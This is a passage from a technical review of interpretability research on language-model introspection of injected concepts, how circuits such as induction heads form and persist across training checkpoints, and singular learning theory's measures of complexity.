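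This explanation fails for some larger models. Lindsey found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, checked the same thing in Gemma3-27B, using a version of the test that also shows the model a picture. With a blank grey image, the model detected 44.7% of injections and gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. Injection never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions.

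### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the circuit in Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected about 38% of injections on average, with no false alarms, but the rate varied widely by concept, from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk.

Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Macar and colleagues reset the output of one component at a time to its average value from uninjected runs. Resetting the MLP in layer 45 reduced detection the most, while resetting whole attention layers had very little effect.

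To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of MLPs. A transcoder splits an MLP's work among a very large number of units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Two groups of features mattered.

The *gates* make the model more likely to answer "No". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. The hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers* are mostly in earlier layers, just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes the network's activity in one particular direction, and together they reduce the gates' activity. The carriers for "granite" include a feature for geological terms, while other carriers respond to informal interjections and appear for many concepts. When Macar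 and colleagues reset all the carriers during an injection, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled.

Resetting a gate therefore means switching it back on. Suppose a gate has a resting activity of 10, and the model answers "No" as long as the gate stays above 5. An injection excites carriers that together subtract 7, so the gate falls to 3 and the model answers "Yes". If a researcher sets the gate back to 10, the "No" returns, even though the injected vector is still present and the carriers still respond to it.

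Macar and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, by copying activity from injected runs into runs without an injection:

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the layer-45 MLP in injected runs | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Reset the gates in injected runs | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Reset 441,000 carriers in injected runs | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy gate activity from injected runs into ordinary runs | about 0% | up to 25.1% |
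| Copy carrier activity from injected runs into ordinary runs | about 0% | about 10.5% |

Nothing was injected in the last two rows, so every "detection" there is a false alarm. Quiet gates alone can therefore make the model report an injected thought up to a quarter of the time. Resetting fewer than 200 gates removes about three-quarters of the real detections, so most of those depend on the gates going quiet.

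The gates seem to control whether the model reports a concept more than whether it has access to the concept. When Macar and colleagues wrote the start of the answer, so that the model only had to complete a sentence about what the thought was, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. With the gates reset, it did so 46.2% of the time.

### Limits of ablation in practice

Macar and colleagues chose the gates because they push towards "No", so it is not surprising that switching them back on produces more "No" answers. But they also picked the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes", and resetting those made no meaningful difference. Detection in this model therefore seems to work by removing a "No" rather than adding a "Yes", which nobody could have known from the way the features were chosen.

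The result for the carriers is harder to interpret, because some of the fall in detection may just reflect a weaker injection. Resetting all 441,000 carriers also cut the model's success at completing the sentence from 57.7% to 38.3%, so the reset probably erased part of the injected concept along with the evidence that something was wrong.

A transcoder is also only an approximation, and in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that its features may not match the model's own computation. They also object that Macar and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers. Their experiment avoids both problems. The prompt contains ten labelled positions, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected position or answer "none", and they score only the first piece of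 its answer. Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten, and answered "none" in 88% of trials without an injection.

In this task the important parts were attention heads. Changing the output of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it named. The same arrangement appeared in models from three families. But Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma3-27B. Both findings may be right, because an ablation identifies the parts that matter for a particular question put to a particular model, and here both the questions and the models differ. If both are right, there is no single circuit for detecting injections.

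### Injected thoughts or anything unusual?

Singh and colleagues accept that some models can tell injected trials from normal ones, but doubt that the models are detecting injections as such. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activity" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a general anomaly detector would score the same as a tampering detector.

To separate the two, they added trials that changed only the prompt, without directly altering the model's activity. The prompt began with a long string of sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" and "You can't stop thinking about X". Four of the five open models tested often labelled these trials as injections, and the fifth hardly ever reported an injection of any kind. Gemma3-27B labelled 48.5% of the obsessive prompts as injections, compared with 10.9% of the real injections and none of the control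 trials.

This result counts against the view that the model detects tampering, but the comparison is a little unfair. The model could only answer that a thought had been injected or that none had, and neither answer describes a prompt that orders it to obsess about olives. "Injected" may have been closer. The real injections also differed from those of Macar and colleagues. Singh and colleagues got their best detection rate for Gemma at layer 8, whereas the traced circuit responds to injections at layer 37, where the model does much better.

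Singh and colleagues dealt with the first problem by adding "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer, but the models still couldn't separate the two kinds of interference. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulations. This result is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that responds specifically to tampering.

Other experiments also suggest that the models detect something fairly general. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly reduced detection. For injections in the later layers, however, stopping early made the model mention the right concept much less often, so it could apparently detect that something had happened without identifying the concept.

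Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with a reworded prompt, Gemma3-27B reported injected thoughts for 93% of their pictures of objects, even though they had injected nothing. When shown an apple, for example, it reported the thought "temptation". With that wording, an ordinary association was enough to produce the report. A false-alarm rate near zero therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and may not stay near zero if either changes.

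The experiment by Zou and colleagues is some evidence against this. They wrote a concept's name at one of the ten positions instead of injecting the concept there. The models rarely picked out that position, so an odd word in the text did not have the same effect as an odd vector in the activity. But one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than a page of commands to think only about the concept.

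Zou and colleagues also argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, the dependence runs through the model's internal activity and not through text it has already produced, and the report does more than put the changed state directly into words. A general anomaly detector can introspect by that standard. Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means, since both sides could accept every number above.

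### Responding to a state and representing it

A model could distinguish injections from prompts perfectly and still fail the stricter requirement of Singh and colleagues that a monitor represent the state it monitors, not merely respond to it. They illustrate the difference with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every layer of a language model uses the activity of earlier layers, so using that activity cannot by itself meet the requirement.

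They admit that philosophers disagree about what representation requires. They don't offer a decisive test, but they list some evidence that would help. If a feature represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality. Later parts of the network should use it as information about the network's processing, for example to make an answer more cautious. It should also be possible to separate what the feature represents from the cue that sets it off.

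The traced circuit partly meets these demands. It does more than respond to excessively large activity, since concepts with larger vectors were, if anything, slightly harder to detect. It also does not depend on a single direction in the network's activity. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, and for each pair they injected the difference between the two vectors and then the reverse of that difference. If detection depended on how far the activity moved along one line, at most one of the two injections could trigger it, but both triggered it in 23.3% of the pairs.

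There is much less evidence on the remaining demands. These experiments show the model using the gates only to answer the researchers' question, and nobody has shown that it becomes more careful when the gates become less active. The evidence on other kinds of abnormality is also slightly discouraging. Macar and colleagues trained a fixed vector that, when added to the model's activity, raised detection of injections by about 75 percentage points. But it also reduced the model's detection of replies that the researchers had written on its behalf from 36.3% to 16.1%. The vector also made the model terser and more assertive, so this is weak evidence about the gates themselves.

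The circuit counts as self-monitoring in the broad sense, but it does not meet the stricter condition. It looks like a default "No" that many small signals can switch off, and that description explains all the experimental results. A useful next step would be to give Gemma3-27B the obsessive prompts and measure the activity of its gates. If the gates became inactive, that would be good evidence that this circuit is a general anomaly detector. If they stayed active while the model still claimed an injection, the false reports would have to come from somewhere else.

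### Several effects and one set of results

Even if further experiments settled what the gates do, that would not explain why the network has them.

Macar and colleagues looked for the ordinary text that most strongly activates the gates. The most important gate responds just before an emphatic "no", as in a shop website's answer to whether its wheel covers will scratch the wheels, or the phrase "can't say no" in a news story. Another gate responds to phrases like "look no further". The gates may therefore help the model predict the word "no" in ordinary writing, as well as deny that it has injected thoughts. When the gates are less active, the model can report an injection. On Cummins's account, each of these roles can be a function of the gates, relative to an analysis of a different capacity.

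Detecting injections is very unlikely to be the effect that training selected. Lindsey notes that the Claude models never experienced concept injection during training, and the same is presumably true of Gemma. Lindsey concludes that the mechanism must have developed for "some other functional purpose". That doesn't quite follow, because the capacity could be a by-product with no purpose of its own, but several other purposes are plausible:

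- Training may have selected the gates for predicting "no" in ordinary text.
- It may have selected them for stopping an assistant from claiming things without evidence. This would fit the finding that the circuit appears only after the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.
- It may have selected the whole circuit for noticing when the network's activity doesn't fit the text, which could help with garbled or contradictory documents.
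- It may have selected the carriers one by one for recognising geology, astronomy and so on, in which case their joint effect on the gates is an accident.

In all four cases, resetting the gates would cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem even when they ask only what a circuit does now. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. In one well-known set of experiments, researchers tagged the cells there that were active while mice explored a new place, then reactivated those cells while giving the mice electric shocks somewhere else. When the mice returned to the original place, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories.

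According to Mace, at least six proposed functions of the dentate gyrus fit these results. The cells might store the whole memory or only part of it. They might hold an index to a memory stored elsewhere rather than the memory itself, or they might help keep similar memories apart. The researchers reported storage because earlier work had led them to look for it.

Mace mainly blames two things. Experimenters cannot hold the rest of the circuit fixed while they change one part, and they must supply the candidate functions themselves, because an experiment can only distinguish the candidates it was designed to separate. Mace argues that the best remedy is to vary the task until the candidates predict different results. One team suppressed the dentate gyrus while mice recalled a place where they had received shocks. The mice still remembered it, which seemed to rule out a role in recall. But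 when the team introduced a similar, harmless place, the same treatment made the mice confuse the two. The region was contributing to a more specific kind of recall, which the original task could not reveal.

Researchers who study artificial networks mostly avoid the first difficulty because they can rerun exactly the same input, freeze any part of the network and change a single feature. The second difficulty remains. Macar and colleagues asked about injected thoughts and found a circuit for answering such questions. If they had started with questions about wheel covers, they might have found some of the same gates and named them differently.

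Varying the task could produce a much better list of what the gates do, but it could not show which effect explains why they are there. The size of an effect in the finished network does not show this either. Researchers have measured the gates' role in detecting injected concepts more carefully than any of their other effects, yet training almost certainly never rewarded this detection.

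## What saved checkpoints show about formation and persistence

Researchers with checkpoints can repeat an ablation on earlier copies of a model to see when each of a circuit's effects appeared. If a circuit already works early in training and one of its effects appears only much later, that effect can't be why the circuit formed, though it may be why the circuit stayed.

### Measuring a circuit at every checkpoint

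The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the circuit, such as how much attention a head pays to a particular earlier word.
2. Compute the measure at every checkpoint, using the same test inputs.
3. Ablate the circuit at every checkpoint and record how far performance falls.
4. Line up the curves with the training loss and with any change in the data or the stage of training.

The third step needs a control, because removing almost anything damages a network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of parts of the same number and type:

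necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ normal accuracy

Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, 70% with random parts ablated, and 22% with the circuit ablated. The circuit's necessity is then (70 − 22) ÷ 80, or 60%. The measure is not very informative at checkpoints where the model is still guessing, because ablation can't lower its accuracy much.

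Researchers also have to decide which circuit to measure. They can find a circuit in the finished model and trace the same parts back through earlier checkpoints, but this misses any part that mattered early and later dropped out. Or they can search again at every checkpoint, and then the result will depend on the search method. Li and Subramani compared the circuits that two standard methods found for the same task, and the circuits shared 23% of their combined parts. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. Changing methods partway through a series of checkpoints could therefore look like a large change in the model.

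### Public checkpoints and the gaps between them

Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open language models. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens (words or word fragments), so most neighbouring checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. A related collection, PolyPythias, contains repeats of some of the training runs with different random seeds.

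The other main source is the OLMo family. The earliest public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE, a version that uses only some of its weights for each token. OLMoE already has induction heads by then, so its public checkpoints cannot show them forming. OLMo-2 1B is better for studying formation because a special release has 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, from the start of training to about 76 billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this release.

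OLMo 2 models also have a useful change of training stage, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The first stage uses mostly web text and takes at least 90% of the computation. The second, called mid-training, uses the best web text, curated sources and synthetic mathematics, while the learning rate (the step size) falls steadily to zero. For the 7B and 13B models, the developers then merged several mid-training runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows one of these runs as a representative, which is reasonable, but no single series of checkpoints covers a merged model's full history.

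*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on prompts where each label had appeared only once. The model produced a label for 60% to 73% of these prompts at the first three checkpoints, and for 3% to 17% at the last three. So it learned to withhold a label somewhere between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens of training. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the change was sudden or took most of that interval.

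### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

The best-known finding of this kind concerns induction heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds what followed B earlier and makes C more likely. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed these heads through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their work in detail.

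Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads were responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. They scored it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. A loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th gives a score of −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed, the score improved sharply, and the training loss had a small bump.

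*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads usually appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of very different sizes. Immediately afterwards, the models learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, a task that uses induction heads.

The timing counts against any account in which the heads formed long before or long after the ability appeared. It does not show that the heads caused the ability, because something else could have produced both. Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head specialise in the same part of training, so other kinds could have caused the ability. They also describe a controlled experiment in which many heads improved gradually and their combined effect produced a sudden jump in performance. Such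 a jump therefore need not mark when any particular head formed.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that they can be "reasonably sure" the heads are responsible for the abilities that appear with them. They base this on the shared timing and on patching experiments, which confirmed that the heads matter for the tasks. Olsson and colleagues went further and changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form, which moved the jump in in-context learning earlier.

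Even if induction heads did produce the jump in in-context learning, training may have selected them because they helped with a narrower kind of text, such as repeated names or computer code, and the broader improvement may have been a by-product. Testing this would require splitting the training updates during that window by type of text.

### Abilities that outlast their parts

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested whether circuits stay largely unchanged by further training once they form, using up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test inputs were random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and then A appeared again. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, its attention to B was at least 50 times its attention to an average position.

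Two-thirds of the final induction circuit was present after 2% of training in Pythia, 0.8% in OLMoE and 0.3% in OLMo. But Xu found that of the heads that passed the test either early or at the end, only 33% passed both times in Pythia and OLMo, and 29% in OLMoE.

These numbers are less dramatic than they sound, because the final circuits have only three or four heads and each one makes a big difference. In OLMo, the circuit began with one head, two others joined it, and none dropped out. Each model also comes from a single training run, so what happened to a particular head may be an accident of that run.

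Pythia and OLMoE did lose induction heads during training. In OLMoE, the attention that the two strongest early induction heads gave to the right token fell from 165 and 156 times the average to 3 and 1 times by the end of training. The second head still contributed to induction, although its attention alone suggested that it had left the circuit, as the first head's did. When Xu removed the second head from the finished model, accuracy on the artificial test fell by 3.1 percentage points, which is most of the 4% to 5% that the finished models scored. The head had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, a step that induction also needs.

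Three early heads in Pythia, by contrast, stopped contributing during training. Removing them soon after they formed caused a 10.2-point drop, but removing them at the end of training caused none. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token of the text regardless of what it is. A head that loses the pattern that identified it may therefore still do essential work or may stop contributing, and only the ablation distinguished these two cases.

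A circuit for grammar reorganised even more. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They used one run of the 1-billion-parameter model and ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model. The ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, which fell to 91.7% by the end.

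Meanwhile the circuit changed a great deal. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they supported the right verb, then counted how many of the top neurons were needed to pass two tests. Resetting those neurons to their average activity had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and copying their activity from the matching singular or plural sentence had to move the preference at least halfway to the other verb. The number usually fell, though unsteadily, through the first half of training and then levelled off. In the larger model it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

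The most important attention heads also changed during training. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 initially carried the information about whether the subject was plural, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

Better grammar doesn't explain this later reorganisation well, since accuracy didn't improve and the models' average preference for the right verb hardly changed. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, spread-out circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one, but they have not tested this. A general pressure towards simpler solutions could also explain it. The only clear link to the loss comes from two of the smaller models, whose neuron counts rebounded sharply when spikes in the loss briefly disrupted training.

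### Copying before suppression

A part may also at first worsen performance on the task it later seems to help with. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences that mention Mary and John going to a shop and then stop after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Early in training, the models tended to choose "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling during this period. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine more runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, with an average low of 27.7%.

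Dahiya and Blondin traced the errors to a set of heads that copy the repeated name into the output. When they replaced these heads' output with its average on prompts without a repeated name, the models shifted towards the right answer. When they changed the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name, confirming that they copy.

In the finished 160-million-parameter model, another head lowers the probability of the repeated name. At step 2,000, less than 1% of this head's attention went to the second "John". By step 3,000, 85% did, and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the head's final weights into the early model. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name. In two larger models, the same operation closed 68% and 41%.

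The copying heads were making the loss worse on sentences of this kind, so helping with such sentences can't be why they formed. Copying names presumably helped on other text, though Dahiya and Blondin did not test that. Testing only the finished model would have been misleading about the earlier stage. When Dahiya and Blondin scrambled the model's internal state at the second "John", the preference for "Mary" improved at step 2,000 but collapsed at the end of training.

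Tigges and colleagues describe copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of a repeated word when earlier layers already predict it strongly. Such a head corrects the network's own unfinished prediction, so it is a very simple self-monitoring circuit in a broad sense. If the suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin found work this way, their experiment shows a monitor forming just after the error it corrects.

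Dahiya and Blondin consider whether the error caused the monitor to form, since suppression may become useful only once another circuit is promoting the wrong name. But they point out that the training data could also explain the order in which copying and suppression formed. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to change how copying develops and see whether suppression changes too.

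### When is it still the same circuit?

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Sean Trott asks when we can say that two models have the "same circuit". The question also arises for two checkpoints of one model, and the answer affects whether a circuit has a single history of selection.

Tigges and colleagues identify a circuit by its algorithm. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, then worked out what role each head played. Different heads filled the roles at different times, but for the task with Mary and John, the overall algorithm stayed the same once it had formed. The reversal that Dahiya and Blondin found happened while the ability was still forming, so the two results are compatible.

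Whether the algorithm stays the same is the right standard for someone who wants to know if an explanation of a model will survive further training, but it is too weak to support a claim about selection. Bird wings and bat wings do the same job, but they evolved separately, so the history of one does not explain why the other exists. The same might be true of two attention heads that carry out the same step at different points in training.

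We also can't use a circuit's position to tell whether it has persisted. A head at a given place in the network always has a continuous history, even if its job changes, because every weight equals its earlier value plus the updates since then. The OLMoE head, for example, stayed in the same place when it switched from induction to finding repeated tokens.

A selection history requires that the earlier version of the circuit helped cause the later one. The grammar circuit offers some evidence of this. All 21 neurons that mattered in the larger model at step 18,000 were among the 42 that mattered at step 8,000, and 18 of them still mattered at the end. When the layer-13 head took over, many neurons fed both the old and new routes for a while before switching to the new one. The new head seems to have developed by using signals that the network was already producing for the old heads.

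It therefore seems best to trace the history of each part separately. In the first 2,000 steps, training may have selected the neurons for marking plural subjects. The layer-13 head took over later, possibly under a different pressure. The joint test of that head should use the examples that strengthened it as it took over, because the examples that first taught the model agreement may have strengthened other heads.

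Whether a circuit seems to persist can also depend on the size of the parts used to define it. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are hardly specific to a task. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. A researcher who tracks whole heads and MLPs might therefore find what looks like the same circuit at every checkpoint only because the network keeps using the same general-purpose parts.

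### Why staying is not evidence of usefulness

Why a circuit formed and why it persisted need separate evidence. For example, Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that later turn into function vector heads, which pass on information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Such a head would have formed because of one effect and might remain because of another.

A change of training stage looks like a good opportunity to study maintenance. Li and Subramani measured the circuit for the Mary-and-John task at eight checkpoints from the first stage of OLMo-2 1B, and after two separate runs of the second stage. The circuit's necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the first stage, but fell to between 9% and 13% after the second-stage runs.

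Web text may have been maintaining the circuit, and the curated text may have stopped doing so. But the learning rate changed along with the data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Part of the drop may also come from how Li and Subramani defined the circuit, since they included only parts that were important in at least 95% of the test sentences. If the model began to use different parts for different sentences, this common core would shrink even if every sentence still depended on some circuit. Some evidence suggests that this happened. In a smaller version of the circuit, the share of each sentence's parts that belonged to the common core fell to 7%, from between 19% and 26% for most of the first stage. OLMo-2 1B also has only 272 heads and MLPs, so removing random ones does a lot of damage, which makes the measure less reliable.

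The steadier figures from the first stage show that the model was using the circuit throughout, but training may not have been maintaining it, because sentences like these may be too rare in web text to affect the weights much.

Survival alone is even weaker evidence. When the learning rate is close to zero, as it is at the end of OLMo 2's second stage, a circuit will hardly change even if the training data produce gradients that would change it. Xu found that the number of attention sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. No head that became a sink stopped being one, whereas induction heads formed and later disappeared. Judged by survival, the sinks would be the most useful of these heads, but removing the three early Pythia heads that had become sinks did not harm induction. The sinks may help with something else, but we can't infer what from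 their survival.

A better check would be to weaken a circuit slightly at a late checkpoint and compute the gradient on the data the model was training on at that time. If training is maintaining the circuit, gradient updates on some of those examples should strengthen it again, and those should be examples on which it helps. If no examples have this effect, the circuit is probably left over from earlier training. On the modern-history view, which counts only recent selection, this result would matter more than how the circuit first formed.

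## Separating usefulness from simplicity: evidence from learning theory

A pressure towards simpler circuits could explain why Pythia's grammar circuit came to rely on fewer neurons while the models got no better at grammar. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms inside networks during training, have tried to measure this pressure separately from the pressure to lower the loss.

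### Grokking and weight decay

The usual example of simplicity at work is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets the new ones right.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer learns to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums and first memorised them. It also developed a circuit that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, which works for every sum. Because the researchers knew which signals this circuit used, they could measure its strength throughout training. The circuit grew gradually between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, while the network still did badly on new sums. Accuracy on those sums jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left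 of the memorised answers.

Accuracy on new sums can't be what this circuit was selected for, because the new sums never contributed to an update. Vikrant Varma and colleagues, also in 2023, argued that the circuit's advantage in training was that it needed less weight. Memorising and adding both give the right answers on the training sums, but weight decay penalises large weights. Memorising takes more weight with every extra sum, whereas the addition circuit needs the same amount however many sums there are. With few enough sums, memorising should therefore need less weight than adding. When Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and trained them further on much smaller sets of sums, accuracy on new sums collapsed again.

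Later work has made weight decay look less essential to grokking. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a small network without it. Lucas Prieto and colleagues then reported in 2025 that, without weight decay, rounding errors in the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities can prevent grokking. After they fixed that step, their networks grokked without weight decay. So if someone turns off weight decay and a circuit never takes over, this doesn't establish that weight decay was favouring the simpler circuit, because it may only have been keeping the numbers in a range the computer could handle.

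### How much room the weights have

The total size of the weights is also a crude measure of simplicity. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a better one, the local learning coefficient.

Take all the weight settings close to the current one whose loss is at most a small amount ε higher. Together they fill some volume. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the coefficient λ measures how fast:

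volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

If λ is 3, halving ε cuts the volume to an eighth, ignoring a slowly varying factor. The higher the coefficient, the fewer weight settings would do, and the more precisely the weights must be set.

A weight adds ½ to the learning coefficient if the loss rises with the square of the weight's distance from its current value, ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power of that distance, and nothing if the network doesn't use the weight. Two weights that matter only through their sum add ½ between them, because a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that steepness makes no difference. A loss of 100w² gives the same coefficient as a loss of w², so it is misleading to think of the coefficient as the width of a valley.

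### Trading loss against complexity

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which does not move through the space of weights step by step. It considers every setting at once and gives each a probability that depends on how well it predicts the examples so far. A whole region of settings becomes probable if its loss is low or if it contains many good settings. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the standard approximation for this, in which the learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy:

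free energy ≈ number of examples × loss + λ × log(number of examples)

Suppose a circuit lowers the loss by 0.002 per example and raises the coefficient by 1. With 1,000 examples, it reduces the total loss by 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 but adds a complexity penalty of log(1,000) ≈ 6.9, so learning favors a solution without the circuit. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 20 and the penalty is only 9.2, so learning favors a solution that includes it. The reduction starts to exceed the penalty at about 4,200 examples.

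The difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are about 135 to 1 against the circuit at 1,000 examples and nearly 50,000 to 1 in favour of it at 10,000. The approximation drops some smaller terms, which could change both the odds and the switching point.

A circuit's usefulness grows in proportion to the number of examples, while its complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. With a billion examples, the same circuit would have a usefulness of 2 million and a complexity penalty of 21. According to this theory, simplicity determines which of two circuits is favored in a very large training run only if their losses are almost identical or their coefficients differ greatly.

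### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers start from a checkpoint and sample nearby weight settings. Each step combines a little gradient descent, some random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled settings, multiplied by a scale factor. It is low when many nearby settings have low loss, because the sampling then keeps landing on them.

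Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 of these walks from each checkpoint of a language model with 3 million parameters, using 200 steps per walk and a scale factor of about 22. An average rise in loss of 2 would give an estimate of about 43.

The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and checkpoints from the middle of training are usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates anyway, but regard the reason as an open problem. The true values for transformers are also unknown. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust only the order of their estimates, so they would say which of two heads is more complex but not by how much.

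Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) provide one independent check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that λ log n is, to a first approximation, the extra length of a message that first describes a model and then uses it to encode n examples. A network with a higher λ should therefore be harder to compress, and this was generally true in the Pythia models they tested, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. When they compressed a model by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship between λ and compressibility was close to linear over much of training.

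### Stages, heads and kinds of data

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their small model wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off, without looking at what the model was learning. This gave five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500 it developed heads that attend to the previous token. Induction heads, which rely on these, formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Nothing obvious happened in the last stage. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs.

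The coefficient fell during the third stage, just as the induction circuit was starting to form, even though one might expect a useful new circuit to make a network more complex. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible for the drop, but they haven't tested this.

A coefficient for the whole network can't be attributed to one circuit, so Wang and colleagues also restricted it to one attention head, by varying only that head's weights and holding the others fixed, and to one kind of data, by calculating the loss on that data alone. In the same small model, second-layer heads that had memorised more phrases had higher coefficients, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower ones.

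The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in code-like patterns. When they ablated it, the predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. They add that code may have shaped the head during training, which is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the head's weights now matter more on code.

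The restriction is often necessary. The forum post *developmental stages in multi problem grokking* describes networks that learned addition and multiplication together. The whole network's coefficient fell earlier when grokking came earlier, but its curve did not show separate stages for the two operations.

### Susceptibilities

The coefficient measures how tightly training data constrain a head, but does not show which examples are responsible. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for this called a susceptibility, which estimates how a head's complexity would change if a particular kind of example became slightly more common.

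They don't need to retrain anything to get it. They let the head's weights wander as before and record the overall loss and the loss on one particular token at each step. If the two losses tend to rise together, the head is probably helping to predict that token. If one tends to rise when the other falls, the head is probably making that prediction worse.

Baker and colleagues measured this for all 16 heads of the small model on a large sample of tokens, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The first pattern related to where words begin and end, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four training runs they examined. In a larger search, described in *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026)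 grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They found 510 interpretable groups, about half of which matched features found by a different method.

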